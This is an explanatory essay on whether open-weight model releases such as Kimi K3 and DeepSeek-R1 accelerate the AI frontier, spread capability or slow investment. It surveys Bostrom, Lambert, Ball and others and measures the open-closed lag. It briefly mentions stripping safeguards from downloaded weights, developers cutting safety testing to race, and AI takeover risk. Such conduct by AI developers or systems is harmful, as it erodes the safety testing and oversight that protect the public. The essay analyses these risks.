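# Do open-weight AI releases speed up frontier progress and racing?

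## What an open-weight release contains, and what it would mean to speed the frontier

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Models available only this way are called closed. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, upload their weights to the public site Hugging Face. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify are called open-weight.

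Much of the public argument over open weights concerns misuse, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A separate dispute is about speed. Some people think open releases make the most advanced AI arrive sooner and push companies and governments to take less care. Others think open releases mostly hand out what the leading companies already had. The two camps often use the same words for different things, so this section starts by defining terms.

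### Open weights, open source and the frontier

Most of what the press calls "open-source AI" is only open-weight. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, such as the OLMo models Lambert helped build. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe required by the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the software term. The missing parts matter to the question of speed because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its data and code. A rival who downloads the weights can alter the finished model but still lacks much of the information needed to make the next one.

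Licences also differ. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot requires a company that sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This protects Moonshot's sales but does little to stop a rival laboratory from downloading and studying the model.

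The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. Outsiders can measure only the public frontier, which counts released models. It can lag behind the actual frontier because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the dates of open models with those of the closed models they match, and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

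Some writers use "frontier" more loosely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers open models whose capabilities in risky domains "approach or match" the frontier. That scope is sensible for a safety document, but it can include a model months behind the leader, and publishing such a model does not by itself advance the frontier.

### Three things in one package

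When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also released a technical report, code for running the model efficiently across many chips, and tools for operating AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. People who say that "open weights" speed up AI are usually talking about the whole package. It helps to consider the pieces separately, because a rival can use each one differently and some of them can be released without the weights.

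The weights save a developer the cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The report notes that open weights let groups with less money build on existing systems. Companies do build on open models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on Hugging Face's own data, reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters published between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that had been retrained, compressed, converted or adapted to particular hardware.

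A developer who starts from someone else's weights can do a fair amount with them. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large further round of training and changing some of its layers. K3's weights had been public since July, so any laboratory with enough machines could have tried the same. But the K3.1 Pro files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is too much for any ordinary computer to run. For the largest models, mostly companies and well-funded laboratories can do much with a download.

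The technical report is useful to a different set of rivals. A frontier lab has no use for a weaker model's weights, but it may well want a cheaper training method that the weaker model's developer has found. Moonshot claims that K3's design gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing. If that is even half true, a leading American company could gain more from the description of the design than from the model itself. Developers can also publish methods without weights, or weights with a report that gives few details. So when an idea from a paper speeds up someone's work, the speedup should be attributed to open publication, and a ban on open weights may or may not have kept the paper from appearing.

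Anyone who runs an open model can also collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Closed models can be distilled too, because their outputs are for sale. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights, so rivals could collect the model's answers before they could download it. Publishing the weights frees users from the seller's control. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a company hosting its own model can monitor users and withdraw access, but nobody can do either to a downloaded copy. An open model's outputs cost only the computing needed to produce them, and they compete with outputs that closed companies sell at a markup, so a release can affect a rival that never examines it.

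### Acceleration, spread and racing

Suppose Company A has the best model in the world, and Company B, half a year behind, publishes a model's weights and a paper.

In one version of the story, a hospital network and a few hundred small firms download B's model and start doing things they could not afford before. A's engineers examine the model, find nothing they don't already have, and finish their own next model on schedule. The release has caused spread, meaning that more people and firms have a capability that the frontier already had.

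Suppose instead that B's model is so large that hardly anyone outside B can run it, but the paper describes a cheaper way to train. A adopts the method and finishes its next model in March instead of June, then runs every safety test it had scheduled. This is acceleration, meaning that the frontier has advanced faster than it would have without the release, even though almost nobody else has gained anything and nobody has cut back on safety.

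Or suppose that the paper contains nothing new and few people download the model, but A's managers read the headlines, panic, and cut the testing of a finished model from eight weeks to two. This is racing, which means giving up safety or caution to stay ahead of a rival or to catch one. Governments can race as well as companies. A didn't finish its new model any sooner than it would have anyway, but it tested the model for six fewer weeks.

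In the racing case, A releases its model six weeks early. This speeds up the public frontier, but A doesn't develop any capability sooner. Someone relying on launch dates could therefore mistake racing for faster development of capabilities.

A real release may have all of these effects at once, in unknown proportions. It is a mistake to treat evidence of one effect as evidence of another, and spread is by far the easiest to document. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, were open-weight. That is good evidence that open models have spread, at least among OpenRouter's customers, but not that they have made the world's best model better than it would otherwise have been.

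### The missing comparison

To claim that an open-weight release sped up frontier progress is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had kept its weights private, which nobody can observe. Most causal claims about history have this problem, but it is especially serious here because the parties that secrecy would have delayed are capable, well funded and working on the same problem anyway.

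Commey gives the cleanest statement of the difficulty, in a model built for a neighbouring question: whether withholding a dangerous model slows down attackers more than defenders. The principle is that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. The other routes include developing it independently, stealing it, distilling it from a hosted model, buying access through a middleman and waiting for a competitor to publish something similar. Commey rolls them into a single rate, λ, at which a given actor finds a substitute. The chance that the actor is still without one after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to that actor, then the expected gain from a release, measured t years on, is

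q × e^(−λt).

The gain shrinks over time, because the actor would probably have reached the same point without help. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of a little over a year, and at 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 1.4 years. One year after a release, the expected gain is about 39% of q for attackers and about 50% for defenders. These values of λ are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

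The formula also applies to rival laboratories, but the weights of a weaker model are worth roughly nothing to the company at the frontier, so q is close to zero and λ hardly matters. An open release by a follower could therefore speed up the frontier only in other ways. The leader might learn a method from the paper, another follower might build on the weights and overtake the leader, or the release might change how much money the leader has or is willing to spend. Any argument for acceleration has to rely on at least one of these, and each can be checked to some extent. Commey's model doesn't cover them, since it starts from a laboratory that has already built its system.

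The effect of open release also depends on whether we imagine a world without one model or without any. Suppose ten comparable open models come out in a year. Removing one would change very little, because the next arrives within weeks, but removing all ten might change a great deal. When OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss before release, it judged the added risk to be small, partly because of what existing open models could already do. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the paper reporting that assessment, also warns that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier" to dangerous levels with no single one marking a clear step. The warning is about misuse, but the same reasoning applies to speed. The practice of open release could accelerate AI even if gpt-oss accelerated nothing.

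Outside AI, some competitions allow something like a controlled comparison between secrecy and disclosure. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines how records fall in competitions, including some in theoretical computer science where the organisers kept entries secret for part of the time. Records accumulated faster when everyone could see the entries, and in contests that switched from closed to open at the end of the second day, the pace picked up after the switch. This is decent evidence that disclosure can speed up a frontier, but it is much less clear how far the finding applies to AI. Contestants are all attacking one fixed problem, and a new attempt costs them little, whereas a new attempt at the AI frontier may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

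Open releases have coincided with enormous growth in spending on chips and a steady flow of discoveries inside closed companies, so faster progress at the frontier after a big release could have any of several causes. Researchers also can't withdraw an open model to see whether progress slows because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

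### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

The remaining evidence is indirect, and much of it depends on release dates. The dates up to August 2026 below are from Lambert's timeline, and the last two are from Raschka.

| Weights public | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) |
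| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, also called Z.ai (China) |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) |

Meta led open-weight releases in 2023 and for most of 2024, with Mistral as the main European contributor. The lead passed to China during 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, came out that January, and Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations a few months later. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open language models, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had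 723 million. During this shift, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2 more than five years earlier, but the release did not reverse the trend.

Downloads are a poor guide to who has the strongest model, however. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. Test scores are a better guide, and Chinese open-weight models also lead on them. On 3 December 2026, Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model, with 337 points on an index of general capability, and Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American one, with 323. The strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

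*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese laboratories release their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. Amazon described its open-weight model Ergo as an attempt to fill the gap in American open models. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip division, told Khaleej Times (*Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026) that there was "a miss in the market" for an open model from an American company of Amazon's reputation. Ergo came first among American open-weight models in Amazon's own coding tests, but it trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the company's internal software engineering evaluation (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

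## Three views of what open releases do to frontier progress

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, people who thought it was a very good model disagreed about how it would affect the companies ahead of it. Some expected the competition to make those companies move faster (the acceleration view). Others expected OpenAI and Anthropic to carry on much as before, with cheaper models following a few months behind (the spread view). A few, including a senior employee of OpenAI, expected open models like K3 to slow frontier progress (the braking view). The acceleration view is the oldest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined it most carefully, and he ended up less sure of it than one might expect.

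### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether more openness would make AI arrive sooner, and whether that would be good. He considered the short, medium and long term separately. By openness he meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, not releasing model weights. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were presenting their latest research at conferences, but no company was giving away anything like Llama.

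In the short term, opening up existing research mostly lets more people use it. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, so one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, since so much AI research was already public.

In the medium term, developers have time to do new research and turn it into products, so their incentive to do research starts to matter. Bostrom's answer for this period depends on whether developers are open because of a general rule, such as a law, a regulation or a strong cultural norm, or whether a single developer has chosen openness while everyone else carries on as before.

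The worry about a general rule goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A company that must give its ideas away can't charge much for them, so it has less reason to look for new ones, and over time the loss of those ideas may outweigh the benefits of sharing. Bostrom took this seriously but gave reasons why companies would keep doing research. They need to do original work to keep up their ability to understand other people's. Copying takes time, so an inventor gets a head start even without secrecy. A company can also profit from something that the free idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away its program and sells support. The best young researchers want to publish to show what they can do, so a laboratory that hopes to hire them has to let them. Sharing also saves researchers in different organisations from duplicating each other's work.

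Bostrom called the overall effect of a general rule of openness on technical progress "ambiguous". He added that slightly slower progress might still leave people better off, because they would pay only the cost of running existing technology. A large slowdown would outweigh that gain.

Bostrom was more confident that openness speeds up AI progress when a single developer chooses, perhaps out of altruism, to be more open than its commercial interest suggests. Other companies can still protect their own ideas, so they keep most of their incentive to invest while the field benefits from what the developer shares. He called the effect on the pace of AI "plausibly positive", especially when the developer shares theory or better processes. But he noted a possible exception in an economic model that Saint-Paul published in 2003, where free innovation by a philanthropist can crowd out so much commercial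 innovation that growth falls.

Bostrom's "plausibly positive" verdict fits Llama and Kimi K3 badly, even though Meta and Moonshot each chose to publish. He assumed that the money a developer loses by being open would otherwise have gone on consumption with no effect on technology, but a company that earns its money from its models might well have spent it on training the next one. He also distinguished theory and process improvements from "a particular product that directly competes with commercial alternatives", which is what an open-weight chatbot is. His verdict therefore applies more naturally to Moonshot's technical report than to its weights. And if ten companies each decide on their own to publish, a closed company loses about as much revenue as it would under a general rule of openness, and Bostrom didn't know whether a general rule would speed up or slow progress.

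His long-term analysis concerns AI that matches or exceeds human ability in general. Such a system raises what he called the control problem of making it do what its designers intend, and the political problem of getting the people in charge to use it for the common good.

Faster progress has mixed effects on both. It would bring the benefits to more of the people now alive, almost 1% of whom die each year, and it might let a superintelligent system prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. It would also leave less time to solve the control problem. But Bostrom gave these effects relatively little weight, because he did not expect marginal increases in openness to have "more than a modest influence" on the speed of AI progress.

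He worried more about the race between developers. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so more developers end up close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind a competitor who may be less careful. Safety measures that make a system worse at its job pose the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose it. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

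Tighter competition makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, which Bostrom counted in its favour. But he also thought that a world with many independent powers might fail to coordinate against new dangers. He concluded that the political effects of a tighter race were negative on balance for someone who mainly wants to avoid existential catastrophe.

### How weights could speed up the frontier

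Bostrom's argument is somewhat weaker when a developer publishes a finished model. Scott Alexander was among those who objected when OpenAI planned in 2016 to be open. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explains that the objectors didn't yet know how much computing power and training would matter. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. Now, he writes, people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong for a laboratory with enough chips to train an open model further, but it is about right for everyone else.

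So safety writers who apply the argument to weights have to explain how a downloadable file helps someone build a better model than any that already exists. Their explanations, taken together, come to four channels:

- Distillation: rivals can learn from the open model's outputs, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, suggests that they might even infer parts of its training recipe from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
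- Shared methods: a developer that publishes weights also reveals the model's architecture, which may contain advances that the other leading companies didn't know about.
- Cheap capability: far more people can afford to experiment with the model and the software around it, and one of them may find something that the leading companies missed.
- Competitive pressure: a good free model pushes closed companies to bring out something better sooner, and the excitement may draw more investment into the field.

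The cheap-capability channel is the one with a concrete example. It comes from *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One participant pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that was never the best of its kind. Hobbyists and researchers used it to develop techniques for controlling the layout of an image, retraining models cheaply, and merging several models into one. The participant thought that language models had followed the same pattern, though less dramatically.

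The person who started the discussion wasn't convinced. Meta and others had published weights without revealing any particularly interesting insight into architecture or training, so in this person's view the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, had not shortened at all. This person also thought that merging models probably had almost no effect on the frontier, and that the useful advances in building agents would have come anyway, because people could experiment through a paid API. This last reply seems to me the strongest in the exchange, because an outsider's discovery on an open model counts as acceleration only if nobody would have made it nearly as soon on a closed one.

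Another participant said that easy experimentation would matter a great deal if existing models are already close to AGI and mostly need the right scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around the model. Thousands of people trying different scaffolds could then bring AGI much nearer. People with downloaded models can't contribute much if the remaining work needs enormous training runs.

Several people in the discussion disliked open releases for reasons other than speed. One agreed that releasing the Llama and Grok weights had done little to hasten AGI, but worried that developers were making open release a habit with no stated stopping point and would find it hard to stop when models became dangerous.

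### The spread view

People who hold the spread view think open models matter a great deal to the rest of the world but very little to the frontier. Nathan Lambert holds this view even though he calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates. In February, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that every few months a new open model prompts talk that open models have nearly caught up, and that he always finds this talk overblown. He put the gap at about six months and thought it was "holding steady".

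Lambert's reasons were that the top American laboratories have far more computing power for research, buy more data and learn from their users. They also have a better sense of which capabilities matter, while public tests are easier to train for. Once open models can do a task, the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". He also attributed much of the catching up to distillation from whatever closed model is strongest at the time. On this account, open developers depend on the leading closed laboratory, which has little to gain from their weights.

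Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks frontier progress depends mainly on computing power. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued from scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing, that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. In his view, it can bring them "to within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with it. He considers the publication of the weights "far less relevant" than the backing of an authoritarian state. Amodei sells a closed model and has long wanted tighter chip controls, so this view suits his interests, but he was also arguing against a ban on his open competitors.

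A stronger version of this view is that followers will fall further behind. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that almost all frontier algorithmic progress now happens inside the leading laboratories, which "have stopped publishing their advances", so he expected the gap to widen. A LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, which criticises forecasts of AI's near future for leaving out open models, quotes the essay and replies that the gap seemed, if anything, to be closing. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the discussion under the post. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He thought that once AI systems were rapidly improving AI, a one-year lag would be so long that "it means irrelevance". When the post's author asked for evidence, Kokotajlo pointed to the speed of progress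 that his scenario assumes. His conclusion follows from that assumption, but people who expect slower progress have no reason to accept it.

Lambert complicated his own account in the February essay, where he also said that open models "dictate science". When Llama was the strongest open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and their findings influenced later models. By February they were mostly using Alibaba's Qwen. He thought that language model research was moving fast enough for such findings to reach the frontier much sooner than academic results usually do. So the essay, which is about catching up, also describes a way for open models to speed up frontier progress, though Lambert expected it to work slowly.

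Kimi K3 also complicates the spread view, which depends on followers staying behind the leaders. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, published in July 2026, Lambert, the view's best-known proponent, shortened his estimate of the gap and wrote that distillation had contributed to the model only to a relatively small degree, if at all. He still expected American companies to stay ahead, but he was less sure than before. He wrote that China could take the lead outright, because a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher and a laboratory that concentrates on catching up may spend its money more efficiently than one trying to invent the next paradigm.

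### The braking view

The braking view is that open releases slow progress by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2024), responded to claims that open models contribute to racing. She guessed that they don't and that "if anything" they reduce it, since a closed company can charge only for the amount by which its model beats the best free one.

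Her argument drew little attention outside LessWrong, but a much blunter version did two years later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now runs strategic futures at OpenAI, posted some observations about K3 on 17 July 2026, the day after its announcement. According to the copy reposted by onusoz (2026), Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists liked them so much. "In the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex," he wrote, meaning capital spending on things like chips and data centres.

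When pressed, Ball granted that open models get capable AI into people's hands about as quickly as closed models do, according to cloudmagazin (2026). He meant that open models slow progress at the frontier, because investors will hesitate to put billions into a training run if a free competitor soon matches the result. Ball differs from Lambert's February essay in thinking that the spread of capability also affects the leader.

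Ball has a stake in the question, because he works for a company that loses business to free models. But Lambert, who has spent years promoting open models, wrote of him in Interconnects, "He is right." Lambert described two mechanisms. Free models cut closed laboratories' margins, leaving them less profit to put into the next model. Investors also expect the laboratories to be worth less in the end, so they provide less money in later funding rounds. Lambert thought both effects would delay the most transformative AI, though he didn't expect them to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

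Kristian Stout makes the economic reply in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He agrees that parts of the model business are becoming commodities but denies that this must deter investment. Linux replicates many functions of Windows and macOS, and it became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, so the money moved to other parts of the industry. Stout also argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is very valuable and that open weights will eliminate investment in it. If customers keep paying for the best capability, free substitutes are little threat, and if they switch, they have decided that the best wasn't worth its price.

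I don't think the dilemma works against the more modest version of the braking view. A free model could take only a third of a company's paying customers, and the company would then still train a new model, but a smaller or later one. The Linux example shows that an industry can thrive after a key component becomes free, but it doesn't show that the industry will keep spending as much on improving that component. The AI industry could thrive while moving money from training into applications and consulting.

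The investor Tom Tunguz raises a more direct objection. He accepts that closed models may drive the industry forward while open ones copy them, but he thinks competition usually speeds up innovation. He points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, that Moonshot shipped a new architecture with Kimi, and that the whole industry is working harder to catch up with Anthropic's Fable. But OpenAI's saving makes existing capability cheaper without necessarily raising the frontier, and Fable is a closed model, so the effort to catch up with it is weak evidence about the effect of open ones. Moonshot's architecture is his best example, but it would speed up frontier progress only if the leading labs could use it.

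The braking argument applies only to developers that need revenue or investors. Lambert notes that Google and Meta, with enormous cash flows, can fund their models from other businesses. A government that wants the strongest model for military reasons need not care whether customers will pay for it. Ball himself predicted that a world dominated by open weights would probably end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, a result he called "full AI communism" and considered dystopian. Taxpayers might then replace the investors whom open models had scared off, and frontier progress might not slow much.

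### Whether to tolerate a release near the frontier

Deciding whether open releases speed up progress doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model, because people also disagree about whether speed is good. onusoz reposted Ball's remarks with a sarcastic comment that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of knowledge. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) warns that innovation suffers when scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Both agree with a safety writer worried about acceleration that openness helps progress, but they count this in its favour.

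Someone who holds the acceleration view and fears speed would naturally conclude that developers should become less open as they approach the frontier and as the frontier becomes more dangerous. Bostrom considered such a schedule, in which a project starts open and closes later. Information shared long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little to tighten the race at the end. But a developer that keeps the option of closing can't convincingly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

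Greenblatt is a safety writer who accepts some acceleration. His main fear is an AI takeover, which he considers roughly 30% likely. He thinks open weights help researchers outside the companies retrain models, study their internals and learn how they go wrong. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He acknowledges that they help outsiders advance general capabilities, which he considers probably bad, but he expects the safety benefit to be larger. He holds this view even for models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, though he estimates that such releases might kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. He wouldn't campaign for those releases, because the expected death toll is so high and the benefit so uncertain, but he also thinks that people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against them.

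His acceptance has limits, two of which concern speed. He thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can significantly accelerate AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. He also opposes releases that leak substantial advances other leading developers don't already know about. He gave this concern little weight when he wrote in June 2025, because most AI companies leaked their methods anyway. His case for open models would also weaken if safety researchers got better access to closed ones.

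Greenblatt's calculation depends on openness helping safety research more than capabilities research. Bostrom had doubts about this because he expected safety researchers to share their work anyway, so more openness would mostly help everybody else. But he also thought outsiders might be more altruistic and less inclined to fool themselves about whether a system was safe. Greenblatt's position looks stronger for weights than for the code and papers Bostrom had in mind. As one participant in the LessWrong discussion argued, capabilities research is about how to train a better model, while safety research is largely about checking the properties of an existing model, so safety researchers need a finished model to work on.

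On the spread view, a release behind the frontier is fairly easy to tolerate. Lambert wants the best models to reach the public through controlled access several months before similar open models appear, and calls this gap "our natural buffer". Alexander is neutral about open weights, partly for the same reason. He thinks that if the closed companies learn to control their systems, they will have about six months to warn everyone before a dangerous open model catches up. Amodei would not ban any category of model, but would test every sufficiently capable one, open or closed. None of them could be as relaxed about an open model that was alone at the frontier, which Lambert says would pose "serious risks".

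Lambert and Alexander want society to use closed companies' lead over open models to prepare for capabilities those companies have already shown. Bostrom wanted the leader to have a few months' slack so that it could stop and install safeguards. The same lead can't fully serve both purposes unless the followers slow down when the leader does. If the leader stops for six months and the followers don't, the open models catch up and society loses its warning time. The followers might slow down if they do depend on distilling the leader's newest models.

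Some people oppose keeping open models behind the frontier because they fear concentrated power more than faster AI progress. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), argues that this gap would leave everyone else to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He wants openness by default at the frontier, with outside evaluation before release if necessary. He also admits that frontier models need immense capital and that only companies with lucrative other businesses may be willing to give them away, perhaps only for a time, which partly supports Ball's point about funding.

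The same concern about power motivated the open letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories. Microsoft (2026) and the others argued that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a few providers. OpenAI signed later, although its head of strategic futures had just described open models as a brake on investment. A company can think that open models slow the frontier and still oppose a ban on them.

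Ball's position is closer to that than his language suggests. He wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk, but also that the Trump administration's best strategy would be to create enough regulatory risk around Chinese open models that regulated businesses would avoid them. Stout called this protectionism without the usual burden of proof. Lambert accepts the same economic argument but welcomes the result. He argues that slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to work out the hard problems, and that less concentrated power lets more of them have a say. For anyone who wants AI development to slow down, the braking view is therefore a reason to tolerate open models, and perhaps to want better ones, provided that they don't overtake the frontier.

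### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the leader gains anything useful from followers. In the spread view, capability moves from closed models to open ones through distillation and imitation. The acceleration view requires that some capability also move the other way, or that a follower be strong enough to overtake the leader with the help of another developer's weights. So it matters whether Chinese laboratories are close behind because they use the outputs of American models or because of their own skill.

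The acceleration and braking views disagree about how a closed company responds to a good, free rival model. The company might spend more for fear of losing customers, or less because the customers it keeps will pay less. Both could happen at once in different companies. Google can afford to spend more, while a company that depends on its next funding round may have to spend less. Releases would then slow some of the leaders and speed up others, and the effect on the frontier would depend on which of them was ahead.

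A company could also respond by racing, without changing its spending. Bostrom's worry about racing assumes that a developer with a comfortable lead would use some of it for safety. If closed companies already launch as soon as they can, a stronger open rival doesn't make them less cautious, and the race argument against open weights is much weaker. If they delay launches for testing and shorten the delay when a rival gets close, the argument is as strong as Bostrom thought.

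## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the gap can show

People on every side of this argument cite the gap between closed and open models. Lambert saw a fairly steady six-month gap as a sign that open developers follow the leaders. The LessWrong post on AI scenarios cited a narrowing gap as a reason to doubt that the leaders will pull away. Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because people measured different things.

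### Two ways to measure the distance

On a chart of test scores over time, one line follows the best closed model and a lower line follows the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference between the best closed and open-weight scores on the same day.

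Raschka measures the lag for each open model using a common scale from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the developer published the open model's weights. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

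By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without anyone publishing an open model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out. The average over a year will therefore usually be longer than the lag on the day of a big release, which is when headlines tend to come out. The score gap, which was 31 points on this scale on 3 December, changes only when somebody releases a better model.

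Raschka's figures for five well-known releases, each taken on the day the weights came out, are:

| Model | Weights public | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These numbers show no clear trend. Among the Kimi models alone, the gap appears to close fast, but Ergo came out four weeks after K3.1 Pro and was almost three times as far behind.

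The lag also depends on the choice of starting date. Raschka's choice suits anyone who wants to know when people could run a model themselves. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so its lag behind Anthropic as a developer was twelve days shorter, at 52 days. This difference may become more important. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, developers are on the whole taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and their reasons are shifting from safety review to commercial judgement. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced it but took 96 days with Llama 3.1, which is longer than that model's entire lag in the table.

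### Epoch's averages, and why eight points can mean four months

The most widely quoted averages come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. In October 2025, Epoch compared the lines for open and closed models from January 2023 onwards and measured the time between them at each score. Open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch's headline gave as around three. The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

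The gap varies widely around those averages. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, yet Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap again with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch accurately described this gap as slightly larger than the one it had found in October, but the difference is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind. The October figure averages almost three years and the May figure five months, and four months is well within the October interval.

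Epoch's two numbers for 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, also look inconsistent. The best closed score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of a little over six months.

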